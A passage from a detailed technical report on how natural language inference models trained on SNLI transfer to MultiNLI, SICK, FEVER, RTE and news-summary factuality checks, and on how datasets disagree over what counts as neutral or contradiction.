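| BERT | 8.5 | 10.0 |

The loss is larger on SNLI for all six models. Models trained on five genres of speech and prose therefore transferred to captions no better than caption-trained models transferred to those genres. SNLI's narrowness cannot fully explain the poor transfer, since models trained on broader data also transfer poorly to SNLI.

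Williams and colleagues suggest that caption grammar is one reason. Many SNLI sentences present a scene, as in "a black car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and MultiNLI has very few such sentences.

Another reason may be the convention that both sentences describe the same photo. The errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list include two pairs that are contradictions under this convention but were labelled neutral. The MultiNLI-trained BERT mislabelled a caption about a person rolling down a hill in a wagon while someone watches, paired with "A person stares at an empty hill". HBMP mislabelled a caption about a person waterskiing, paired with one about a dog waterskiing.

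Clues in the hypotheses might also favour the SNLI-trained models. This can be checked against Stacey and Rei's scores on the hard SNLI pairs, which are the ones that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier mislabelled when given only the hypothesis.

| BERT trained on | All SNLI test pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.6% | 80.3% |
| MultiNLI | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Difference in points | 10.5 | 9.0 |

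The SNLI-trained model's lead shrinks by only 1.5 points on pairs where the clues fail. If the lead came mainly from having learned those clues, it should nearly disappear on these pairs, so most of it must come from something else, such as the language of captions, the photo convention or patterns that involve both sentences.

### One training genre at a time

MultiNLI's designers meant the mismatched test set to measure the effect of an unfamiliar genre, but it showed almost none. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that five teams entered. No entry scored more than one point lower on the genres withheld from training than on the matched ones, which surprised the organisers.

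Williams and colleagues suspected that differences in difficulty between genres were hiding the benefit of training on the genre being tested. Their ESIM model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 74.7% on fundraising letters, a genre missing from its training data, but only 67.9% on *Slate* articles, which it had trained on.

The first draft of their paper includes an experiment, omitted from the final version, that avoids this problem by comparing different training genres on the same test genre. They trained a simple model on one genre at a time. The model represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so it ignores word order. To keep the training sets similar in size, they used a random 15% of SNLI, about 82,500 pairs. The table shows accuracy on SNLI and on four of the ten MultiNLI genres.

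| Trained on | SNLI | Fiction | Government | Slate | 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 73.9% | 47.1% | 46.2% | 44.6% | 46.4% |
| Fiction | 51.4% | 65.2% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| Government | 44.8% | 55.4% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 55.1% |
| Slate | 47.4% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| Telephone | 47.8% | 59.3% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 53.0% |
| Travel | 46.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 55.0% |

The SNLI-trained model scored at least 6.5 points lower than each of the other five models on all ten genres. For example, the model trained on telephone calls did better on government reports than the SNLI model, which was trained on captions.

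Average accuracy across the five MultiNLI genres with training data was 62.5% after training on the same genre, 55.9% after training on one of the other four, and 46.6% after training on SNLI. Training on a different MultiNLI genre therefore lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and training on SNLI lowered it by a further 9.3.

Captions may differ more from the five genres than those genres differ from one another. But the five genres also share a group of workers and similar instructions, so their hypotheses may contain the same clues. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Clues probably matter more here than they did for BERT, because a model that ignores word order has little else to learn from.

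Some of the scores follow similarities between the texts. The model trained on telephone calls did best on face-to-face conversation, at 63.0%. The one trained on *Slate* did best on the 9/11 report and on *Verbatim*, which Williams and colleagues suggest may be because the magazine covers so many topics. Training on fiction gave the best SNLI score of any MultiNLI genre. Stories, like captions, often describe people's physical actions, though nobody tested whether that explains the score.

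### Fiction and the missing scores

The SNLI-trained model scored 47.1% on fiction, about ten points better than always choosing the most frequent label. It did about equally badly on all ten non-caption genres. Its scores ranged only from 44.4% to 48.1%, and with 2,000 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about two points.

Premise length cannot be the main cause. Fiction premises average 14.4 words, almost the same as SNLI's 14.1, and those from *Verbatim* are twice as long, yet the model scored only 1.2 points higher on fiction than on *Verbatim*.

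Stronger SNLI-trained models seem to have no published scores on fiction or any other single genre. Stacey and Rei compiled all the results they knew of for SNLI-trained models tested on MultiNLI, and these are only averages over the matched set, the mismatched set or both. BERT's 75.5% could therefore combine a good score on government reports with a poor one on fiction, or the reverse.

Fiction is not unusually hard for models trained on other MultiNLI genres. *PADA* (2021) reports scores for T5, a pretrained language model, trained on about 10,000 pairs from four genres and tested on the fifth. The scores are macro-F1, an average of per-label scores that is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced. T5 scored 76.4 on fiction, 75.5 on *Slate* and 83.5 on government text. Its average over the five unfamiliar genres was 78.3, compared with 80.8 on familiar ones. The drop on a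 new genre may be larger than these scores suggest, because the standard T5 models' pretraining included MultiNLI.

### Training on both datasets

If training on SNLI gives models general inference skills, adding SNLI to the MultiNLI training data should improve results on MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues tested this with three models, training each on all of MultiNLI plus a new random 15% of SNLI in each pass through the data.

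| Model | Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | MultiNLI | 51.5% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| | both | 74.7% | 65.2% | 64.6% |
| BiLSTM | MultiNLI | 50.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| | both | 74.0% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | 60.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| | both | 79.7% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

Accuracy on SNLI rose by 19 to 23 points, while accuracy on MultiNLI changed by no more than 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error for 10,000 test pairs. Training on captions therefore helped the models almost exclusively with captions. The competition results are consistent with this. The best system overall, a combination of several networks, did not use SNLI, although Nangia and colleagues had encouraged teams to use it.

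Adding MultiNLI to SNLI did not substantially improve results on captions either. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their six models on all the pairs from both datasets, BERT's accuracy on SNLI rose from 90.4% to 90.6%, ESIM's fell from 88.0% to 87.5%, and KIM's fell from 88.6% to 86.2%.

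## Transfer to encyclopedia claims and news documents

MultiNLI drew its premises from different sources but kept SNLI's format, which pairs one sentence with a shorter one that a crowd worker wrote to fit a label. Fact-checking software has to compare a claim with an encyclopedia page, or a machine-written summary with a whole news article. SNLI-trained models usually do worse on these tasks than on MultiNLI, and the change of genre explains only part of the drop.

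### What changes besides the genre

The premises are much longer than SNLI's, which average 14 tokens. The news articles in one test collection used in *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) average 33 sentences. Thorne and colleagues trained a version of DAM on FEVER. It labelled 80.8% of new claims correctly when given only the sentences that settle each claim, but 63.7% when given whole documents. The claims and their labels were the same, so the additional text caused the 17-point drop.

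About 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12% need sentences from more than one page. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A sentence on one Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on another describes that county as the country's most populous. Neither sentence entails the claim by itself.

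The Flickr captions in SNLI contain few names, but encyclopedia claims depend on them. Suppose the claim is "David Beckham was with United" and the evidence is a sentence about his debut for Manchester United. A reader who accepts the claim has assumed that "United" means the football club and not, for instance, the airline. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo, which resolves most such ambiguities.

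FEVER's annotators, like SNLI's workers, invented their false sentences. They negated true claims or swapped one person or thing for another. Most struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", much as SNLI's workers did, and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the annotation page to discourage this. In news summaries, by contrast, programs produce false sentences by mistake while shortening an article, often by recombining the article's own words.

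### Claims about Wikipedia

Thorne and colleagues also tested an existing DAM trained only on SNLI. Given the correct evidence, it labelled 38.5% of claims correctly, about five points above chance for three equally common labels. The same architecture trained on FEVER scored 80.8% or 88.0%, depending on how the researchers chose evidence for the claims marked "not enough info", for which annotators had recorded none. Sentences from a closely matching page gave the lower score, and random Wikipedia sentences gave the higher one, probably because a sentence on an unrelated subject is easy to recognise. The SNLI-trained model did so badly that Thorne and colleagues did not use it again.

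Later models transfer better. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested SNLI-trained models on several datasets, including FEVER and the three rounds of ANLI. The three encoder models in the table were trained on all of SNLI, while Gemini-2.0-Flash, a large language model, was trained on 10,000 SNLI pairs.

| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | FEVER | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
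|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 42.9% | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| DeBERTa-base | 92.6% | 84.7% | 63.7% | 40.3% | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 53.2% | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 92.6% | 88.3% | 71.6% | 72.7% | 64.1% | 61.5% |

DeBERTa-large scores about 5 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, but 25 points lower on FEVER. Gemini beats it by about 20 points or more on every round of ANLI, but by only 3 on FEVER. If FEVER were difficult mainly because its text is harder to read, the stronger model should have a larger lead there. FEVER's stricter standard for contradiction is a likelier obstacle, as in the claim about Shakira.

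A low ANLI score reflects both the effect of the topic and deliberate difficulty. The first two rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, but people wrote the hypotheses to make models fail, and *Adversarial NLI* describes rounds of increasing difficulty. On rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa-large scores below the 33% that guessing would get. Unfamiliar text could reduce a model to guessing, but a score below that level suggests that the pairs trigger mistakes this kind of model makes consistently.

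### RTE and a comparison across fourteen datasets

The RTE challenges drew mainly on news. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested SNLI-trained models on 14 datasets, one of which they made by merging pairs from four RTE challenges. For datasets with two labels, they added each model's neutral and contradiction scores to get its score for "not entailment". The table shows a selection of their results.

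| Model | SNLI | RTE | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 32.8% | 49.3% | 47.1% |
| Hypothesis-only fastText | 66.9% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Random forest | 54.0% | 60.3% | 53.2% |
| InferSent | 83.7% | 57.7% | 52.7% |
| DAM | 83.1% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| ESIM | 87.5% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| BERT | 90.6% | 70.8% | 62.2% |

BERT does less well on RTE than on MultiNLI's matched genres once guessing is taken into account, although its accuracy in the same experiments was similar, at 70.8% and 73.7%. RTE has two labels and MultiNLI has three, so guessing scores higher on RTE. BERT closes 42% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on RTE, and 61% on MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier does no better than guessing on RTE, so the clues in SNLI's hypotheses don't help there.

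The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is a deliberately simple baseline with 19 hand-made features. Four count the word sequences that the two sentences share, two compare their lengths, seven measure how similar they are as strings of characters and words, and six measure the distance between their word vectors. Every feature compares the two sentences, so the forest cannot learn that "sleeping" in a hypothesis signals contradiction, and it has no representation of grammar. On RTE it still comes within a point of ESIM, a difference too small to be meaningful with 2,876 test pairs. Anything ESIM learned from half a million captions beyond crude similarity therefore gave it almost no advantage on these pairs.

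Zhang and colleagues point out that the forest scores almost as well on the other datasets (53.2%) as on SNLI (54.0%), while every neural network loses at least 23 points. They conclude that some of the networks concentrate on patterns specific to SNLI, which may harm generalisation. But the forest is less stable than these figures suggest, because guessing is easier on many of the other datasets. It beats the most-frequent-label baseline by 21 points on SNLI but by only 6 on the 14 datasets.

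Even 6 points is an overestimate, because the 47.1% baseline is too low. Its scores on the individual datasets match those of a rule that always answers "neutral" or "not entailment". On CommitmentBank, a small dataset in which 48% of the pairs are contradictions, this rule gets 5.9%. Choosing the most frequent label for each dataset would average about 52.6%, based on the label shares that Zhang and colleagues list. The random forest is barely above that level, ESIM is about 3 points above it, and BERT is about 10 points above it.

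The average also combines very different tests. BERT clearly does better than always guessing the most frequent label on only six datasets: the two MultiNLI sets, RTE, CommitmentBank, Multiple Premise Entailment and a diagnostic set of selected linguistic phenomena. On the other eight it gains at most about two points, and on some it does worse. Two of those eight test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, a skill that SNLI does little to teach. BERT's fall from 90.6% to 62.2% is therefore good evidence that SNLI does not teach inference in general, but the 62.2% average is a poor estimate of accuracy on any particular kind of text. It may also be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues used held-out pairs from the 14 datasets to decide when to stop training.

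### Errors that summarisation programs make

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) studied news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* rather than sentence pairs. Crowd workers checked 100 summaries from each of three neural summarisation systems against the articles. The workers found errors in 8% of the summaries from one system and about a quarter of those from the other two, which copied less of the original wording.

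Many summarisation errors come from joining parts of a sentence that do not belong together. One article reported that Prince George might soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth in April, and the summary described Prince George as giving birth. Another article began a sentence with "if newly revised NYPD training materials are approved by a federal judge", and the summary reported the approval as a fact. HANS uses "if" clauses to test for this second mistake. Summarisation programs produce such hypotheses, even though people may seldom write them.

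Falke and colleagues tested whether NLI models could pick out the correct summary from several candidates. If *N*(*d*, *s*) is the probability a model gives to article sentence *d* entailing summary sentence *s*, the score of a summary with *n* sentences is

score = (1/*n*) · Σ max *N*(*d*, *s*), summed over the summary sentences *s*, with the maximum taken over all article sentences *d*.

The score takes the maximum over source sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over summary sentences because each of them needs support. The researchers counted how often an incorrect summary ranked first for 107 articles with both correct and incorrect candidates. They also gave the models 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and counted how often a model failed to prefer the correct one.

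| Model | Training data | Incorrect summary ranked first | Failed to prefer the correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| DAM | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Crowd workers | none | not tested | 16.1% |

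The summarisation system's own ranking put an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of the articles. ESIM replaced 23 incorrect summaries with correct ones but did the reverse 20 times, a net gain of only three articles. When Falke and colleagues applied ESIM to new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Only BERT made a substantial difference.

They suggest two causes, the shift from the training text to news and the models' reliance on word overlap. The table gives little support for blaming captions in particular. ESIM was trained only on captions, yet it made the fewest mistakes on the sentence pairs, though its lead over BERT is within the margin of error. Reliance on word overlap fits the examples better. One article describes a house, built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife, that opened for inspection a day after his death. An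 incorrect summary sentence describes the home as "built for inspection". ESIM gave this sentence a 96% probability of entailment and the correct alternative 94%, while BERT gave them 96% and 99%. Nearly every word of the false sentence occurs in the source, so a model that mainly checks for shared words would probably accept it.

### Scoring an article sentence by sentence

Other researchers had given NLI models the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, with results only slightly above chance. Laban and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in length, since the models had learned from single sentences. Their simpler method uses the same formula as Falke and colleagues, with stronger models. They illustrate it with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. An NLI model gives these entailment probabilities:

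| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985. When the same model receives the whole document and summary at once, it gives a probability of 0.91 that the summary follows, so the unsupported sentence has little effect on the result. The table also shows an editor which sentence to check.

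For a full article of 33 sentences and a summary of three, the model likewise makes 99 comparisons and keeps the highest of the 33 scores for each summary sentence. The longer the article, the more likely the model is to find support where there is none. If each article sentence had an independent 1% chance of wrongly getting a high score, the chance of at least one such mistake among 33 would be 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. Laban and colleagues therefore developed a second version that considers all the scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and converts the counts into one score, using weights learned from artificially altered summaries.

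Both versions were tested on six collections of news summaries that people had checked for errors. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on correct summaries and accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing gets 50%. All the models in the table are large encoders.

| NLI training data | Whole article and summary | Sentences, highest score | Sentences, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
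| SNLI | not reported | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| MultiNLI | 56.4% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting the text raised balanced accuracy by 14 to 17 points for the model trained on MultiNLI alone. Most of its poor performance on news therefore came from difficulty with long inputs. Adding VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, to the training data removed almost all of this problem without splitting.

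SNLI was the worst training set for news, which Laban and colleagues expected because captions are so unlike news articles. The SNLI-trained model scored about 4 points lower than the MultiNLI-trained model with the highest-score method and 11 points lower with the other. These differences are approximate because the researchers used publicly available models that differed in more than their training data. The SNLI-trained model did better sentence by sentence than the MultiNLI-trained model did on whole articles, so giving a model the wrong length of text can lower its score more than training it on captions. All these scores also depend on some labelled news summaries, which the researchers used to set the cut-off between correct and incorrect for each collection.

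Comparing single sentences fails when a summary sentence combines facts from different parts of the article. The claim about the Rodney King riots would get a low score against each of its two supporting sentences. Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two neighbouring article sentences, which improved the results by less than one point. This would not help with the Rodney King claim, because its evidence comes from two different pages.

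### Checking the output of language models

Language models also add statements that their sources do not support, and NLI models have become a common way to find them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), describes a system that extends the sentence-by-sentence approach. A language model first splits a text into short claims. The system then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives 31 passages ranging from the whole document to a few sentences, and compares each claim with all of them. A claim's score is

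max *P*(entailment) − max *P*(contradiction),

with each maximum taken over the 31 passages. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole text. The larger passages give it a chance to combine separate facts, which single sentences do not. The NLI model inside it is a DeBERTa trained on five datasets, including MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI but not SNLI. It beat methods with similar computing needs on three of four benchmarks, but the researchers did not compare it with MiniCheck, the best-known specialised checker of this size.

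MiniCheck is a family of small models trained to decide whether a document supports a sentence. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that one version reached 83.1% accuracy on about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for the much more expensive GPT-4o and 57.4% for always answering "true". A larger version was trained on 14,000 ANLI pairs and 21,000 machine-written examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that it falls well behind the best large language model on claims that require multi-step reasoning, but that additional training on such claims helps.

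Changes of wording can still mislead these checkers. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. The scores of all six checkers they tested changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but its scores shifted when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, especially in legal text. SummaC's scores also shifted on such rewrites. Models that had learned to associate negation with contradiction would be expected to behave this way, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

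Full-length news articles remain difficult. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares published systems on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with 29,320 claims. In mid-November 2026, the six systems with the best averages had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% to 79.5% overall, but only 63.9% to 67.8% on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Hobbs and Hinson's system uses up to three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It scored 79.5% overall and 76.5% on these summaries.

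Some of the remaining errors on news may be labelling errors. Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample of examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including this one, and judged about 7% mislabelled and 9% ambiguous. Among the CNN and *Daily Mail* examples, corrections and removals reduced the number labelled unsupported from 47 to 21, while the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. Under the original labels, a checker that accepted summaries wrongly labelled unsupported would have lost points for correct answers. However, people re-examined an example only if at least one model had disagreed with the original label and given a convincing explanation, so the review may favour language models and would have missed mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators.

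## When datasets mean different things by the same label

All six SNLI-trained models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did worse on SICK than on MultiNLI, even though SICK ought to be the easiest dataset for them to transfer to. Many of SICK's sentences come from captions in Flickr8k, the photo collection that Flickr30k extends, so SICK and SNLI describe some of the same kinds of scene and possibly some of the same pictures. They also use the same three labels.

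| Model | SNLI, trained on SNLI | SICK, trained on SNLI | SICK, trained on MultiNLI | SICK, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 86.1% | 54.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 54.3% | 47.9% | 54.5% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 55.8% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6% | 56.7% | 51.4% | 57.1% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 59.1% |

About 56% of SICK's pairs are neutral, according to the label counts in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Always answering "neutral" would therefore score higher than four of the six SNLI-trained models and come within half a point of the other two.

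Neither a change of genre nor a lack of ability in the models can explain this. BERT beats the BiLSTM by 20 points on MultiNLI but by only 2 on SICK. When Kalouli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SICK's own 4,500 training pairs, less than 1% of the number in SNLI's training set, it scored 85.3% on SICK's test set.

Moosavi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they improved two MultiNLI-trained models. For each word of the hypothesis, they added a number measuring how similar it is to its closest match in the premise. One model's accuracy on Glockner and colleagues' one-word substitutions rose from 41.8% to 78.7%, but its accuracy on SICK rose only from 54.0% to 54.6%.

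### Sentences made by editing captions

Marelli and colleagues built SICK from photo captions and short descriptions of videos. They first simplified each sentence, removing names, modal verbs and references to time, and made sure it had a finite verb. They then used rules to produce three new sentences from each simplified one, for instance by adding a negation or switching between active and passive. A native speaker removed ungrammatical results, and crowd workers chose a label for each sentence pair.

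This procedure produces neutral pairs unlike those in SNLI. In an example from Moosavi and colleagues, a woman takes eggs out of a bowl in one sentence and cracks them into a bowl in the other, so the two sentences share most of their words. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI usually add new information, so few neutral pairs in either training set overlap this much.

The instructions differed too. SICK's workers received one example for each label and no strict definitions. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* that the workers did not know the sentences came from pictures. They therefore had no reason to assume that both sentences described the same scene.

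### One pair, two correct answers

In one SICK pair, the premise is "A young child is running outside over the fallen leaves", and the hypothesis describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list the pair among BERT's errors because its label is "neutral" and the SNLI-trained model predicted "contradiction".

A reader who does not know that these sentences are captions can take "a young child" in the second one to be a different child. One child could be running while another lies on the road, so the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, and the pair is neutral. SNLI's workers had to decide whether the hypothesis could describe the same photo. They would most likely picture one child, who cannot be running and lying down at once, and choose contradiction. BERT also chose contradiction, as it had learned to do from SNLI's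 labels.

Bowman and colleagues had already noticed this pattern in the recurrent network that scored 46.7% on SICK. The network labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, so it must have got fewer than half of them right.

### What was wrong with SICK's labels

SICK's workers did not apply the looser reading consistently either. In logic, if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, found 611 SICK pairs that break this rule. In 603 of them, A contradicts B but B is neutral towards A. In the other eight, A contradicts B but B entails A. This could happen because different workers labelled the two directions.

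Some of the 611 pairs were ungrammatical, nonsensical or mislabelled. The researchers blame most of the others on indefinite articles and the lack of instruction about who the sentences refer to. In one such pair, the first sentence has "a fearful little boy" on a climbing wall and the second has "a fearful little boy" on the ground. Workers saw a contradiction if they imagined one boy, but not if they imagined two.

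To correct the labels, the researchers assumed that both sentences were about the same people and event, but only if the sentences were simple and close in meaning. Under this assumption, a sentence about a man getting out of a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. They call this a compromise because it ignores the difference between "a man" and "the man", and they admit that "close in meaning" is hard to define.

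In the 2019 experiment, Kalouli and colleagues tried to settle the matter with better instructions. Twelve graduate students relabelled 224 SICK pairs in both directions. The students had to imagine the first sentence as a picture caption and assume that a man in red trousers mentioned in both sentences was the same man. Their labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases.

The new instructions did not remove the confusion between neutral and contradiction. One pair described two sumo wrestlers fighting and a man riding a water toy. The student's explanation for choosing contradiction was that "the subjects and activities are completely different", but the researchers wanted "neutral" because the sentences have no person or event in common. SNLI's labels often follow the student's reasoning. For example, SNLI labels a boy carrying a ball in a field of flowers, paired with "dog in pool", as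 a contradiction. The researchers consider this a mistake, but it is reasonable under SNLI's instructions, because a caption about a dog in a pool would be a false description of a photo of a boy in a field. Two projects can therefore separate neutral from contradiction differently even when both ask people to imagine a picture.

In a 2022 study, Kalouli and colleagues re-annotated all of SICK. They ran five logic-based inference programs on every pair and kept the original label if enough of the programs agreed with it. They labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years. Each of these pairs could get one label for strict logic and another for common sense.

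Under strict logic, 699 of the 5,605 originally neutral pairs became contradictions, while only 34 contradictions became neutral. SICK's original labels thus used a much narrower definition of contradiction than the corrected ones. The new labels still differ from those SNLI's workers would have chosen. The programs label a pair "neutral" unless they can prove otherwise, so many pairs about unrelated scenes probably stayed neutral.

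### Merging neutral and contradiction

Datasets with two labels avoid some of these disputes. The pair about the running child is "not entailment" whether the sentences describe one child or two. McCoy and colleagues chose two labels for HANS because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for the sentences they were studying.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label removes only the boundary between those two. People also disagree about how strict entailment should be. Kalouli and colleagues give the example of a woman cutting a tomato. Most people would accept that she is slicing it, but logically she might be cutting it into cubes. Among the pairs they labelled by hand, switching from strict logic to common sense added 155 entailments, from 1,063 to 1,218, but only 22 contradictions. Most of the difference between the two standards is therefore at the boundary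 between entailment and everything else, which a two-label dataset keeps.

How researchers convert a model's three-label output into two labels can move this boundary again. Suppose a model gives a pair probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. If they take the highest of the three, as McCoy and colleagues did, the answer is "entailment". If they first add neutral and contradiction, as Zhang and colleagues did, the answer is "not entailment", by 0.60 to 0.40. The same model can therefore score differently on the same test.

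### When people disagree about the answer

Careful instructions would not produce a single correct label for every pair. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected 50 judgments on each pair they took from five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE. People moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" without seeing any numbers, as the 2022 study by Kalouli and colleagues explains. The disagreements did not disappear with more annotators, so carelessness alone did not explain them. Models trained to predict one combined score for each pair did not learn to be uncertain in the way people were.

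Annotators can disagree even when only one answer is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an annotation project in which people disagreed because some of them failed to imagine an alternative scenario. Usually only one of their answers was correct.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new votes per pair on the usual three labels. It includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched development set, all of which had received only three of five votes for their gold label. Because disagreement no longer indicated careless work, the researchers tested workers on pairs with nearly unanimous answers and blocked those who did badly. About 40% failed the entrance test.

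| Premise | Hypothesis | Original votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

(The premises are shortened.) The second label looks like a mistake that more votes can correct. Collecting more votes on the first only confirms that people are evenly divided, and half of the annotators would not count a model's answer of "neutral" as an error.

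The majority label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabelled MultiNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The true shares of the full sets are probably somewhat higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel pairs with stronger agreement.

A short calculation shows why five votes are often too few. Suppose 40% of people would call a pair an entailment and 60% would call it neutral. The chance that at least three of five independent voters choose entailment is

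10 · 0.4³ · 0.6² + 5 · 0.4⁴ · 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

In SNLI, one of the five votes belongs to the person who wrote the hypothesis. If that person meant it as an entailment, only two of the other four have to agree, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 · 0.4 · 0.6³ ≈ 0.52.

A label that most people would reject would then become the gold label more often than not.

Nie and colleagues found that leading models were almost always right on pairs with high agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. They question the value of further improving accuracy on the low-agreement pairs, and argue for testing whether a model can predict how people's votes will split. The models they tested did this poorly.

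Disagreement among annotators limits what an accuracy score can mean, but it explains little of the drop in accuracy from SNLI to MultiNLI. Pairs with only three of five votes make up about 15% of SNLI's development set and 16% of MultiNLI's, so they should lower both scores by similar amounts. The shares of changed labels differ by only 1.3 points, whereas BERT's accuracy falls by 15 points.

### Retraining on SICK

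If SNLI-trained models fail on SICK mainly because the two datasets define their labels differently, then training them on some SICK examples should recover most of the lost accuracy. Bowman and colleagues tried this with their recurrent network. They kept the weights it had learned from SNLI and replaced only the final layer, which turns its output into label probabilities. They then added vectors for new words and trained the whole network further on SICK's 4,500 training pairs.

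| Training data | Accuracy on SICK's test set |
|---|---|
| SNLI only | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 80.8% |

The further training raised accuracy by 34 points, to slightly more than the 77.6% that the network had scored on SNLI. However, the network reached 71.3% without SNLI, so much of the gain could have come from learning SICK from scratch. The last two rows show that starting from SNLI removed a third of the errors that the network made when it learned from SICK alone. This is the clearest sign that SNLI had taught it something useful, which the original score of 46.7% had not shown at all.

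The further training could change every weight in the network and teach it SICK's characteristic sentences and any clues they contain, so this experiment does not show that only the boundary between labels needed correcting. On the third RTE challenge, no version of the same method gave competitive results. Bowman and colleagues say the 800 training pairs were too few for the network to adapt to unfamiliar text. RTE-3 differs from SICK in both its text and its size, so this result does not show which difference mattered more.

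Kalouli and colleagues' new labels for SICK allow a more direct test because the sentences stay the same. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on SICK with either the original labels or the new, strictly logical ones, then tested them on the 575 test pairs whose labels differ between the two versions. The table gives their accuracy against the new labels.

| Training labels | BERT, changed pairs | RoBERTa, changed pairs | BERT, unchanged pairs | RoBERTa, unchanged pairs |
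|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1% | 19.5% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
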